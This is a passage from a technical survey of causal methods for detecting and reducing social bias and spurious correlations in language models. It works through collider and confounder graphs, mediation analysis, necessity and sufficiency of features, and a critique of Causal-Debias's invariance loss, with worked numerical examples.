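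The prompt X is a collider because E and S both shape it, so conditioning on X can make E and S dependent. Data selection adds to this dependence because certain subjects usually come with certain logical structures in real text. For example, people write far more often about smoking causing cancer than about cancer causing smoking.

To see how this affects the answer, expand P(Y | X) over the possible values of E and S:

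P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | s, e, X) · P(e, s | X)

Only S has an arrow into Y, so the first factor reduces to P(Y | s). Splitting the second gives

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | s) · P(s | X) · P(e | X, s).

Gui and Ji attribute the contamination to the last factor, P(e | X, s). That can't be right as it stands. For each s, these probabilities add up to 1 over all values of e, and e appears nowhere else in the formula. What remains is

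P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | s) · P(s | X),

so any contamination has to enter through P(s | X), the model's reading of the logic. If the subject matter e is obvious from the prompt, Bayes' rule gives

P(s | X) ∝ P(s | e) · P(X | s, e).

The first factor is how often this logic went with this subject in the training text, and the second is how well it fits the wording of the prompt. Suppose the wording of a puzzle about smoking, as the model interprets it, favours "no" by three to one, but this subject went with "yes" nine times out of ten in pretraining. The odds of "yes" are then 9 × 1/3 = 3, a probability of 75%. If the puzzle used invented words, which have no association with either answer, the odds would be 1/3, a probability of 25%. A model that could infer the logic from the wording without error would not be affected, because the wording would outweigh any association from pretraining. The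 collider does harm only when the model infers the logic imperfectly and the new puzzles do not follow the pretraining pattern.

After pretraining, the association is stored in the weights and can affect every later prompt. Gui and Ji represent it as an unobserved confounder U:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | s, u) · P(u) · P(e | u) · P(s) · P(X | s, e) / P(X)

In this formula, U points to the subject matter E and to the answer Y, but in one passage Gui and Ji describe the path as running from U to S and then to Y. If U affects Y only through S, a model that works out the logic correctly avoids the bias. If U affects Y directly, familiar words in the prompt can pull the model towards a familiar answer even when it has the logic right. Gui and Ji seem to intend the direct version, because they explain that E and Y both consist of words and that U may correspond to misplaced attention from one to the other.

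Either way, the arrow to cut is U → E. Their post-training method replaces the events in each prompt with random letters, so the prompt no longer contains the words that trigger the association. They derive Σ P(Y | s) · P(s | X) for the debiased prediction, but the biased formula from pretraining reduces to the same expression. The algebra therefore doesn't show that the method removes any bias, and the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

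Gui and Ji tested for the inherited association in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. They used PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic puzzles, and CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each set had one version that agrees with common sense, one with events swapped so that it no longer does, and one with random strings in place of names. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

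| | Common sense | Swapped | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, GPT-4o-mini | 83.5 | 61.3 | 78.0 |
| PrOntoQA, GPT-4o | 85.0 | 67.0 | 78.3 |
| CLadder, GPT-4o-mini | 56.4 | 59.1 | 56.5 |
| CLadder, GPT-4o | 55.6 | 55.7 | 55.8 |

The PrOntoQA results fit the graph well. Misleading names lower accuracy by around 20 points, and meaningless names recover most of that loss. CLadder shows no such effect. Accuracy there was not far above the 50% expected from guessing, which might have hidden an effect, but GPT-4o reached 70% to 72% on all three versions when it wrote out its reasoning. The inherited confounder is evidently strong for some tasks and negligible for others.

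Writing out the reasoning also raised GPT-4o's score on the swapped PrOntoQA puzzles from 67% to 80%, compared with 86.5% on the common-sense ones. This suggests that much of the bias acted by making the model misread the logic. The remaining gap could be a direct effect of U on the answer, or just faulty reasoning.

### Embeddings and deeper layers

An inherited association must be stored somewhere in the network. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Does Debiasing Inevitably Degrade the Model Performance*, divide the possibilities in two, and they use the letters differently. D is the gender imbalance in the pretraining data. X is now the embedding of an occupation word, the vector that the network looks up before any other processing. K stands for the weights of the layers that process the embeddings, and Y is the gender the model predicts, for example by continuing "The nurse said that"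 with "she". They propose three mechanisms:

- D → X → Y: the imbalance distorts the embedding of "nurse", which biases the prediction.
- D → K → Y: the imbalance distorts the later layers, which for instance attend to the wrong words.
- D → X → K → Y: the later layers amplify an error in the embedding.

According to Liu and colleagues, gender-swapped training data affects all three mechanisms, methods that subtract a gender direction from the vectors affect the third, and penalties for unequal treatment affect the first and third. They argue that debiasing tends to make models worse because the existing methods all end up changing K, which also holds most of the model's knowledge of language. They say only the first mechanism can be corrected without loss, by changing the embeddings and leaving K unchanged.

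Their argument splits the total bias in two. Let x and k be the actual embedding and weights, and x₀ and k₀ the correct ones:

E[Y | x, k] − E[Y | x₀, k₀] = (E[Y | x, k] − E[Y | x₀, k]) + (E[Y | x₀, k] − E[Y | x₀, k₀])

The first bracket is the total direct effect, which comes from the faulty embedding. The second is the natural indirect effect, which comes from the faulty weights. For example, a model might continue with "she" 90% of the time. If correcting the embedding lowered this to 60%, and correcting the weights as well lowered it to 50%, the embedding would account for 30 percentage points of the bias and the weights for 10.

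The split is a valid identity, but it proves less than Liu and colleagues claim. It shows that someone can change X while keeping K fixed, but not that the change has no side effects, since every later layer also depends on the embedding. Because nobody knows the correct embedding, they replace E[Y | x₀, k] with an even chance of "he" and "she". They define the fully corrected model, E[Y | x₀, k₀], the same way, so they actually minimise the total bias. Their method shifts the embedding until the whole network gives a balanced answer, which may introduce errors into the embedding that offset those in K.

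The experiments, on four sizes of GPT-2, partly support the claim that only the embedding route can be corrected without hurting performance. In the smallest model, the average score on nine language tasks was 73.0 before the embedding correction and 73.1 after it. But one of the rival methods, which removes gender directions from the model's vectors, also scored 73.1, so it preserved performance too.

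The effect on bias depended on the test. StereoSet is similar to CrowS-Pairs, and 50% again means no preference. On its items about gender and occupation, the largest model's score improved from 55.1% to 51.0%. On SEAT-6, the two largest models still scored 1.09 and 1.03 after the correction, which indicates a strong association between gender and career. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method works less well where the later layers contribute much of the bias. By their reasoning, a good part of the bias in the larger models probably follows a route that they consider hard to correct.

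### Tracing the route inside the network

Researchers can use causal mediation analysis to look for the route by experiment instead of assuming one. The method splits an input's effect into the part that passes through a chosen component, such as a neuron, and the part that does not. Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, applied it to models that had been debiased, fine-tuned or both.

For the prompt "The engineer said that", they measure the odds of the less stereotyped pronoun:

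y = P(she) / P(he)

The intervention changes "engineer" to "woman" in the prompt. The total effect is the resulting proportional change in the odds, y, so if the odds go from 0.5 to 2, it is (2 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 3. The indirect effect of one neuron is the proportional change in y when the prompt keeps "engineer" but the neuron takes the value it would have had for "woman". If the odds then go from 0.5 to 0.55, the indirect effect is 0.1. The direct effect is the proportional change in y when the word changes but the neuron keeps its old value.

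In untreated GPT-2, the average total effect was 2.87. Debiasing lowered it to 2.05 with CDA and to 1.86 with dropout. Fine-tuning on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, lowered it to 0.12 without any debiasing. Jeoung and Diesner conclude that fine-tuning may act as an additional round of debiasing.

That conclusion is doubtful because a model without stereotypes would have a large total effect. It should give "he" and "she" even odds after "The engineer said that" but still strongly prefer "she" after "The woman said that". A value of 0.12 means replacing the profession with an explicitly gendered word raised the odds of the matching pronoun by only 12% on average. It seems more likely that training GPT-2 as a toxicity classifier damaged its ability to predict the next word, including the ability to match pronouns to nouns.

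The standard bias tests give conflicting results, so they don't resolve the question. Jeoung and Diesner also fine-tuned GPT-2 on RtGender, a set of online posts labelled by the author's gender.

| GPT-2 | CrowS-Pairs | SEAT-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 56.9% | 0.14 |
| Fine-tuned on Jigsaw | 47.7% | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuned on RtGender | 46.2% | 1.36 |

Both kinds of fine-tuning brought the CrowS-Pairs score closer to 50% but strengthened the association between gender and career on SEAT-6, especially on the data whose labels concern gender. For BERT, CDA followed by Jigsaw gave a CrowS-Pairs score of 42.4%, which is slightly further from 50% than untreated BERT's 57.3%, although Jeoung and Diesner treat lower scores as better.

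The neurons with the largest indirect effects were mainly in the first two layers, counting the embeddings, and these also changed most in fine-tuning. This appears to support the embedding route of Liu and colleagues, but the test itself may produce some of the pattern. Changing one word of the prompt changes that word's embedding first, so the earliest layers necessarily carry the whole difference before later layers spread it through the sentence.

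Other researchers find the bias elsewhere. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) cites work that locates GPT-2's gender-biased attention heads, which control how much the model draws on each earlier word, mostly in the last four layers. It notes that studies of individual neurons also find the biased ones mostly in the final layers, though in some models they are in both the first and last layers.

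The location may not even be stable. Jeoung and Diesner found that the most influential attention heads were in layer 0 of untreated GPT-2, in layers 1 and 5 after CDA, and in layer 10 after fine-tuning on Jigsaw. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, studied the connections between components instead, in GPT-2 and Llama 2. They gave the model a prompt such as "Afghan people are so" and replaced the signal on one connection with the signal from a neutral version of the prompt. The importance of the connection is the resulting change in a bias score L:

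importance = |L(prompt, do(connection = neutral signal)) − L(prompt)|

The connections important to the bias were concentrated in a few layers, but which ones mattered changed when the prompt began with "As expected". It also changed after fine-tuning on text unrelated to the bias, after which the bias was the same size but passed through different connections. Disabling the biased connections also hurt other abilities, such as recognising names and judging grammar, because the model uses the same connections for those tasks.

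This makes it less useful to find and remove biased components before fine-tuning, since training may move the bias. It also seems to conflict with the finding of Yahia and colleagues that an internal state copied from a base model restores a stereotype equally well in its instruction-tuned version. The results may differ because they copied a whole internal state at one point in the network, which could keep its meaning while the individual connections around it change.

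### Comparing the graphs

| | Main assumption | Possible test | Where to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | The causal factor alone determines the label, and the two factors can be separated | Compare labels across groups for sentences that make the same evaluation | The fine-tuning data and loss |
| Gui and Ji | Subject matter has no bearing on the right answer, and a model can identify it without bias | Swap or scramble the names in a prompt and compare accuracy | The prompt, during training and use |
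| Liu and colleagues | Errors in the embeddings can be corrected separately from errors in later layers | Correct only the embeddings, then measure the remaining bias and any lost ability | The embeddings of occupation words |
| Jeoung and Diesner | Changing one component shows what it does in normal operation | Find the components again after fine-tuning, and check their effect on task decisions | The neurons or heads with the largest indirect effects |

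The first two graphs are compatible, and there is evidence for both routes. The network that Steed and colleagues trained without pretraining shows that the data route can produce bias on its own. GPT-4o had trouble with the swapped logic puzzles without any fine-tuning on them, which shows that the inherited route can too. Where gender does not help to predict the labels, any bias in the fine-tuned model is more likely to be inherited, so changing the prompts or the embeddings makes more sense than adding a penalty to the loss.

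## Which features of a text are causal and which are spurious?

A developer using Zhou and colleagues' graph has to decide which parts of a text belong to the causal factor and which to the non-causal one. The decision depends on the task. For example, a pronoun is irrelevant to a film review's verdict, but it shows who won in "Anna told Paul that she had won".

Even within one task, the correct answer may depend on a feature that researchers call spurious.

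### Necessity and sufficiency

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares a director's name in a film review with the word "not" in natural language inference. The review "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" is still positive if the name is blanked out. In the inference example, the premise is that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts it. If "not" is blanked out, nobody can tell what the label should be, because the missing word might equally be "also".

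They describe the difference with two quantities borrowed from Pearl. Let xᵢ be the feature, x₋ᵢ the rest of the text and y the label, and let Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) be the label the text would have if someone set the feature to xᵢ. The probability of necessity is

PN = P( Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y = y ).

This takes a text that has both the feature and the label, and gives the chance that the label would change if a random word that fits the context replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency is

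PS = P( Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y ≠ y ).

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding a feature to a text that has neither the feature nor the label would produce the label. Averaging over contexts gives each feature one PS and one probability of necessity (PN). Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS. "Spielberg" has a low PN and a low PS, so a model should ignore it. They give "not" a high PN and a low PS, so a model should use it, but only together with other words. Counterfactual invariance, which requires that a prediction never change with the feature, is the right goal only for features like "Spielberg".

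To estimate PN, they had a masked language model replace the feature and then relabelled the results by hand. PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap (the share of a hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise), and 0 for an added "!!". As an example of word overlap, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but not "The teacher paid the doctor" or "The actor liked the doctor". These figures are rough, as they are based on 20 examples.

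A feature's effect in a particular text can also differ from its average effect. A film's title is usually irrelevant to a reviewer's verdict, but in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic" the title is the only evidence of it. The word "not" can also be irrelevant. If the premise is that a woman was happy, a hypothesis in which she angrily remarks "This will not work!" contradicts it because of "angrily".

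The formula for PS doesn't quite capture the informal idea that a sufficient feature settles the label by itself. It considers only texts with a different label, so it measures the feature's power to change a label. Adding "not" to a hypothesis that follows from the premise usually produces a contradiction, while adding it to an unrelated hypothesis usually leaves it unrelated. If the two kinds of hypothesis are equally common, the PS of "not" is about one half, which is not low. The problem is clearer in an artificial task that Joshi and colleagues built from sequences of ten numbers. The label depends on whether the first two numbers match, and a 2 anywhere in the sequence reverses it. They treat the 2 as a spurious feature, but its PS by their formula is 1, since adding a 2 always flips the label.

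Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, use a definition closer to the informal idea. They had eight configurations of Claude, GPT and Gemini models match clients with financial advisers using 18 facts about each client. A fact's necessity score was how often changing it changed the choice, and its sufficiency score was how often the choice stayed the same when they hid the other 17. For the facts the models named as most important, the necessity and sufficiency rankings correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35. These scores describe what a model relies on, which may differ from what determines the right answer, but the distinction between necessity and sufficiency is evidently still useful for recent models.

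A word can be correlated with a label both causally and spuriously. "Not" affects whether a hypothesis contradicts its premise, but crowdworkers also tend to write contradictions by negating the premise. A model is therefore right to rely on "not" to some extent, but it can rely on it too much. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), which automates the search for shortcuts, still uses a looser definition of spurious correlation that includes any association between a feature and a label.

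### Experiments with "!!" and word overlap

Joshi and colleagues tested whether common remedies for shortcuts work on both irrelevant and necessary features. They used RoBERTa-large and MNLI, a large collection of premise–hypothesis pairs that people have labelled as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The irrelevant feature was "!!" at the end of a hypothesis. They arranged for a quarter of the hypotheses to have it and for 90% of those to be neutral. The necessary feature was word overlap.

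The first remedy was to balance the data, so that every label is equally common whether or not the feature is present. One experiment balanced the labels within each group of pairs, then trained a model on one group and tested it on the other. For "!!", performance was about the same across groups, but for word overlap it varied widely. After training on pairs with more than 80% overlap, the model did badly on pairs with less than 20%, especially when the right answer was entailment, even though overlap did not predict the label during training. High-overlap and low-overlap pairs seem to require different knowledge. Recognising that "the whole week" means "the entire week" requires knowing a synonym, while inferring that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place requires knowing some geography.

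This comparison favours "!!" because Joshi and colleagues added it to otherwise ordinary sentences, so the two groups differed in little else. The model also trained on only one group, whereas balancing in practice keeps both. The experiment is good evidence that texts with high and low overlap differ in many other ways, but weaker evidence about how well balancing works when a model trains on both.

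The second remedy was to erase the feature from the model's internal representation. Iterative null-space projection trains a linear classifier to detect the feature from the model's vectors, removes the directions the classifier used, and repeats. After about 300 rounds, word overlap had become much harder to detect, and accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap had dropped sharply. Erasing "!!" had no significant effect on accuracy. With negation, accuracy held up better at first and then fell suddenly. The same choice arises with Sent-Debias, which subtracts gender directions from a model's vectors. The subtraction should do little harm to a classifier of film reviews, but it removes information a model needs to resolve pronouns.

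Balancing the data doesn't erase a necessary feature from a model's vectors. Joshi and colleagues measured how easily a simple classifier could read each feature from the vectors, with higher scores for features that were easier to read. For word overlap, the score was 3.5 after ordinary training and 3.6 after balancing. For "!!", balancing lowered the score from 47.6 to 10.2, though another debiasing method left it slightly higher, at 48.5. Their explanation for why necessary features remain is that a model that has learned what "not good" means must represent it in a way that lets one recover "not". By the same reasoning, being able to read gender from a model's vectors doesn't prove that the model misuses it.

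They also found that two tests of the same weakness gave very different results. Both used pairs with high overlap in which the hypothesis did not follow. RoBERTa-large was right on 56.2% of pairs from HANS, a set built to catch models that rely on overlap, and on 93.6% of pairs selected from MNLI itself. BERT scored 12.9% and 82.5%. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so a model can fail by misreading "probably" rather than by relying on overlap. This is hard to avoid with a necessary feature, because the test's designer can only keep the overlap and change the label by changing something else, which the model may get wrong.

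The percentages are out of date because they describe models from 2018 and 2019, but the distinction between irrelevant and necessary features doesn't depend on any particular model.

### Finding causal words by matching

Joshi and colleagues think domain knowledge is often enough to judge whether a feature is necessary. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) try to find causal words automatically, with a method similar to matching treated and untreated patients in medical statistics.

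They first fit a simple word-count classifier and keep the words with large weights as candidates. For each candidate, they delete the word from a sentence that contains it. They then search the training data for the most similar sentence with the opposite label, after deleting a different candidate from that sentence. For example, "This was an amazing book" matches "This was a boring book". They measure similarity as the cosine between BERT vectors for the remaining words. If a word's best match scores above 0.95, they count the word as causal.

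The method is fairly precise but misses many causal words. On Kindle book reviews, it picked 23 words, and annotators considered 19 of them (83%) causal. On film reviews, 27 of its 32 choices were right. But the annotators had marked 76 causal words among the Kindle candidates, so the method found only a quarter of them.

Wang and Culotta then replace the causal words with antonyms and reverse the label. For example, "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" becomes a positive example after they change "boring" to "interesting". CDA for gender instead swaps non-causal words and keeps the label. In the Kindle data, "free" was common in bad reviews, and adding the new examples shrank its weight from −1.41 to −0.92. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 62.4% on reviews that people had edited to reverse the verdict. It fell from 88.8% to 86.6% on the original test set, because the spurious correlations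 still held there.

Matching can fail in several ways. A rare word may have no close match, which explains many of the misses. Matching can also identify the wrong word as causal. "This is a Spielberg film" in a positive review could match "This is a boring film" in a negative one, and the method would then count "Spielberg" as causal, although "boring" changed the sentiment. And a word like "not", which occurs in both positive and negative reviews, may never get a large enough weight to become a candidate, even when it is necessary.

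Their companion paper, *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020), averages over many matches instead of relying on the best one. With labels of 1 for positive and −1 for negative, the estimated effect of a word w is

τ(w) = (1/N) Σ (label of s − label of s\*),

where the sum covers the N sentences s that contain w, and s\* is the closest match to s, whatever its label. A positive sentence with "refreshing" matched a negative one with "rare", which adds 2 to the sum. A positive sentence about the direction of "spielberg" matched a positive one about the direction of "kevin", which adds 0.

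The average is unreliable when the matches are poor, so Wang and Culotta trained a second classifier to separate genuine from spurious words. It used the estimated effects and the quality of the matches, and learned from a few hundred hand-labelled words. Its scores on four datasets ranged from 0.66 to 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It wrongly counted "parasites" as irrelevant to whether a comment is toxic. They also point out that a word's effect can depend on its context. "Joke" is favourable in a sentence about someone who tells funny jokes, but unfavourable in "This movie is a joke".

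A yes-or-no answer may be the wrong aim in any case. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, give the example of "8/10" in a film review. It can mislead a classifier if the text is plainly hostile, but it is useful evidence if the text is ambiguous. They propose that the model should learn the feature's true effect on the label, τ, and one way to enforce this is a penalty:

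total loss = task loss + λ · (f(X, 1) − f(X, 0) − τ)²

Here f(X, 1) is the model's output for a text with the feature, and f(X, 0) is its output for the same text without it. Setting τ to zero penalizes any reliance on the feature. The experiments used an equivalent method, adding texts to the training data with the feature switched and the labels adjusted to match τ.

Estimating τ is difficult because some words almost never occur in some contexts. "Kill" hardly ever appears in a text about a happy event, so there is little to compare. The estimator is designed to handle this, and on BERT it estimated the effect of a good rating at 53 percentage points, compared with 72 for a naive estimate. The benefit of using the true effect is less clear. On film reviews, overall accuracy was 89.4% with the estimated effect and 89.3% with an effect of zero, but average accuracy over the four combinations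 of verdict and rating was higher with zero (68.0% against 63.4%). On comments containing "kill" and similar ones without it, the estimated effect did slightly better on both measures.

The same estimator gave a more troubling result on online comments labelled for toxicity. The word "gay" raised the chance of a toxic label by 22 percentage points and "black" by 13, while "guys" had no effect. Bansal and Sharma suggest that the first two effects may reflect annotator bias, which would be the arrow from N to Y missing from Zhou and colleagues' graph. Some of the effect could also be confounding that the estimator failed to remove. But if the annotators were biased, a better estimate would only reproduce their bias more accurately. Matching has the same weakness because it also takes the labels as given. Deciding whether a protected attribute should influence an answer requires a standard from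 outside the data.

### Which influences of a protected attribute are permissible?

In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) imagine an analyst who needs fictional job applicants to test an employment service. The analyst gives a language model an applicant's sex and age, and the model writes a story that fills in education, employment and salary. If the women in these stories earn less than the men, the difference can arise in three ways. Sex may affect salary directly. It may affect education or employment, which then affect salary. Or the women may differ from the men in age, which also affects salary.

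Let x₀ stand for male and x₁ for female, let Y be salary, and let W be the mediators, education and employment. Y(x₁, W(x₀)) is the salary a person would have if the step that sets salary treated them as female, while their education and employment stayed as they would be for a male. With the signs arranged so that the parts add up, the three effects are:

direct = E[Y(x₁, W(x₀)) | x₀] − E[Y(x₀) | x₀]

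indirect = E[Y(x₁) | x₀] − E[Y(x₁, W(x₀)) | x₀]

spurious = E[Y(x₁) | x₁] − E[Y(x₁) | x₀]

The middle terms cancel, so the sum is E[Y | x₁] − E[Y | x₀], the total difference in average Y between the groups.

| Group and condition | Average salary | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Men as they are | $60,000 | |
| The same men, with only the salary step treating them as women | $57,000 | −$3,000 (direct) |
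| The same men, with education and employment changing too | $52,000 | −$5,000 (indirect) |
| Women as they are | $50,000 | −$2,000 (spurious) |

"Spurious" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this literature. It refers to the part of the salary gap between men and women that is caused by background differences such as age, not by sex. Age may still be a good reason for a difference in salary.

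The analyst in the example wants to remove the direct effects of sex on employment and salary but keep the differences that come through education. The law calls such an exception business necessity, which covers factors that a decision-maker may justifiably use even though they produce a gap between groups. If education is the only permitted factor, the analyst keeps the paths sex → education → salary and sex → education → employment → salary, and removes sex → salary and sex → employment → salary. To be sure of estimating the permitted effects from data without stronger assumptions, the analyst must also permit any factor that sex influences and that affects a permitted factor. For example, permitting employment requires permitting education, because sex influences education and education affects employment.

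Okanović and colleagues apply their method during text generation, without fine-tuning. A separate statistical model, fitted to census or survey data, removes the chosen effects and draws an education, a job status and a salary for the applicant. The language model then writes a story around those facts. When the researchers removed all three effects, the remaining gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all 20 comparisons, across four language models. The language model no longer chose the education, job status or salary, which makes this result less impressive. The method leaves the model's weights, and any stereotypes in them, unchanged. It also needs suitable population data and a believable causal graph.

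Separating the paths matters for fine-tuning because different penalties remove different effects. A developer who swaps "he" for "she" in a finished CV changes the applicant's stated sex but leaves the education and work history alone. A penalty on the resulting change in the prediction therefore targets the direct effect of sex and permits every indirect effect. A penalty that forces average predictions to be equal for men and women also removes differences that come through education. A developer who chooses either penalty takes a position on business necessity, perhaps without noticing.

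Sometimes even a direct effect of a person's group on the answer is correct. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, collected questions whose right answer depends on a person's group. For example, a US shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. They found that prompting a model to be unbiased made it worse at recognising such differences in nearly every case. A model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was.

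Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspect that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, decide whether group membership mattered to each question before answering it. This gave the best score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. The score covers only questions on which the groups should be treated differently, so a model could raise it by treating groups differently on every question. The result still suggests that a model can judge relevance case by case, which a fixed list of protected words does not allow.

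### What a split into two lists of words misses

Hate-speech detection is a good test of such lists because identity words there behave more like "not" than like "Spielberg". The word "Muslim" is not sufficient for a hateful label, since "I am a Muslim" is harmless. But Wang and colleagues, in their questions about harm, hold that assuming a Muslim is a terrorist is worse than assuming an atheist is one. If the annotators share that view, replacing one identity word with another can change the correct label in some sentences.

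The word "Muslim" doesn't belong on either the causal or the non-causal list, because the correct label depends on what the sentence says about the group. If a developer lists the word as non-causal, a penalty like that of Jin and colleagues applies even where the word rightly changes the prediction. Moving it to the causal list removes the penalty, and then nothing discourages the model from flagging "I am a Muslim".

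Zhou and colleagues' causal factor is abstract enough to include such combinations, so the objection applies to vocabulary-based implementations of their theory rather than to the theory itself. For gendered words in film reviews, a vocabulary is probably a good approximation.

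## How does Causal-Debias remove bias during task training?

Causal-Debias uses lists of gendered words to make new versions of the training sentences, then trains the model on its task with an extra loss meant to keep the model's performance equal across groups. The extra loss is weaker than it looks, and the new sentences probably account for much of the reduction in bias.

### Building the training data

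Causal-Debias starts with two word lists. Attribute words, such as "he", "man" and "father" or "she", "woman" and "mother", identify a group. Target words, such as "nurse", "engineer" and "professor", are gender-neutral but may attract stereotypes. Zhou and colleagues select every sentence in the task's training set that contains a word from either list and leave the rest unchanged.

The selected SST-2 sentences include the one quoted earlier, "proves once again he hasn't lost his touch", which has a positive label. The second step replaces the attribute words "he" and "his" with "she" and "her" and keeps the label. A sentence with a target word but no attribute word has nothing to swap, so its copy adds no information about gender.

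Swapping alone changes what ordinary training rewards, even without a causal penalty. In the earlier example of 1,000 film reviews, 90% of those mentioning a woman were positive. Suppose 500 of the reviews mention a woman and the other 500 mention a man. Adding a swapped copy of every review gives 1,000 texts that mention a woman, of which 500 are positive, so the positive share falls from 90% to 50%.

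Zhou and colleagues consider the swapped pairs too uniform to cover each group's diversity, so the third step searches outside corpora. These contain 183,060 sentences from Wikipedia articles, film reviews, Reddit posts, the television series *Friends* and spoken video reviews. The search ranks these sentences by cosine similarity to the selected and swapped ones and adds the top k to the training data. For the example, it found "sachs is a guy with impressive intelligence and passion".

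That sentence has a similar tone but a different meaning, and it is about a man. Zhou and colleagues say that the model should give the same results on the expanded original set and the expanded swapped set because they have the same meaning. This is true of the "he" and "she" versions, but not of the sentence about Sachs. The film reviews in the outside corpora come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of SST-2, so some of the "outside" sentences may not be new for this task.

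Zhou and colleagues also give no rule for labelling retrieved sentences, though they state that all three example sentences are positive. They need a rule because one of their experiments drops the invariance loss, keeps the retrieved sentences and trains on the task loss alone.

The simplest way to label a retrieved sentence would be to copy the label of the sentence that prompted the search. This works for Sachs, but similar sentences can have opposite labels, as with "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book". On CoLA, a well-formed Wikipedia sentence could be labeled "ungrammatical" just because it covers the same subject as an ungrammatical one. On QNLI, each example pairs a question with a sentence, so a single retrieved sentence isn't a complete example. The model could instead label the retrieved sentences itself, but then any bias in its labels would enter the training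 data.

### The invariance loss

Training minimises

total loss = task loss + τ × invariance loss,

where τ sets the balance between the two. Let Rₙ be the risk for group n, meaning the average loss on that group's version of the data. The invariance loss is

mean of the Rₙ + variance of the Rₙ.

The variance is supposed to discourage the model from doing better on one group than on another. Compare two possible models:

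| | Risk, men | Risk, women | Mean | Variance | Invariance loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal model | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Equal model | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |

The unequal model has the lower loss, although its risk for women is twice its risk for men. When two groups' risks differ by g, the variance is g²/4. Closing the gap therefore lowers the loss only if it raises the mean risk by less than g²/4, which is 0.01 here.

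Raising τ does not solve this, because τ multiplies the mean as well as the variance. If the task loss is about equal to the mean risk, the total is

(1 + τ) × mean + τ × variance,

so the variance always has less weight than the mean. Giving the variance its own weight, of more than 2 in this example, would reverse the choice. So would replacing it with its square root, the standard deviation, as Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) do in *Risk Variance Penalization*. The unequal model would then score 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 and lose to the equal one.

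Equal risks also don't guarantee equal treatment. Suppose a classifier reads two reviews, each in a version about a woman and a version about a man:

| Correct label | Version | Predicted probability of "positive" | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Woman | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Positive | Man | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Negative | Woman | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Negative | Man | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Changing the man to a woman raises every prediction by 0.2. The method should remove this association between women and positive reviews, but the average error is 0.2 for both groups, so the variance is zero. The bias lowers the error for women on the positive review and raises it on the negative one, and these effects cancel whenever the labels are balanced.

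This bias raises the ordinary task loss on the swapped pairs slightly. With the usual logarithmic loss, the classifier in the table averages 0.231. A classifier that gave 0.8 to both versions of the positive review and 0.2 to both versions of the negative one would average 0.223.

The penalty also depends on how the sentences are grouped. Zhou and colleagues index the risks by demographic group, but they also describe comparing the original set with the swapped set. Each set contains sentences about men and sentences about women, because the original sentences include both. If there are equal numbers of each, a model with risks of 0.20 for men and 0.40 for women has a risk of 0.30 on both sets, and the variance is again zero. The penalty can reflect this inequality only if the developer sorts the sentences by gender.

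### Two readings of the Wasserstein distance

For the loss on a single sentence, Zhou and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance. It measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another:

D(P, Q) = inf E|a − b|,

where a follows P, b follows Q, and the infimum (the smallest achievable value) is over all ways of pairing them. For two labels one unit apart, the calculation is simple. Turning a 90% probability of "positive" into 60% means moving 0.3 of the probability by one unit, so the distance is 0.3. The distance from a 90% prediction to a correct label of "positive" is 0.1.

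The formula in the paper compares the prediction with the correct label, but according to the accompanying text, the distance measures agreement between the predictions for the original and changed sentences. The two versions would behave quite differently.

If the comparison is with the label, the distance is another measure of task error, and both weaknesses above apply. The mean term then repeats the task loss, and only the variance relates to the groups.

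If the comparison is between predictions, the mean term is itself a penalty on bias. The classifier in the last table would have a distance of 0.2 on each review, which would fall to zero only if the predictions were identical. This penalty would need no labels for the retrieved sentences, but it would have to compare each sentence with its own swapped copy. Suppose the predictions for two original reviews are 0.9 and 0.1, and those for their swapped copies are 0.1 and 0.9. If they are compared as a batch, the two sets of predictions have the same distribution, so the distance is zero even though both predictions have flipped.

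### Invariant risk minimisation or risk extrapolation?

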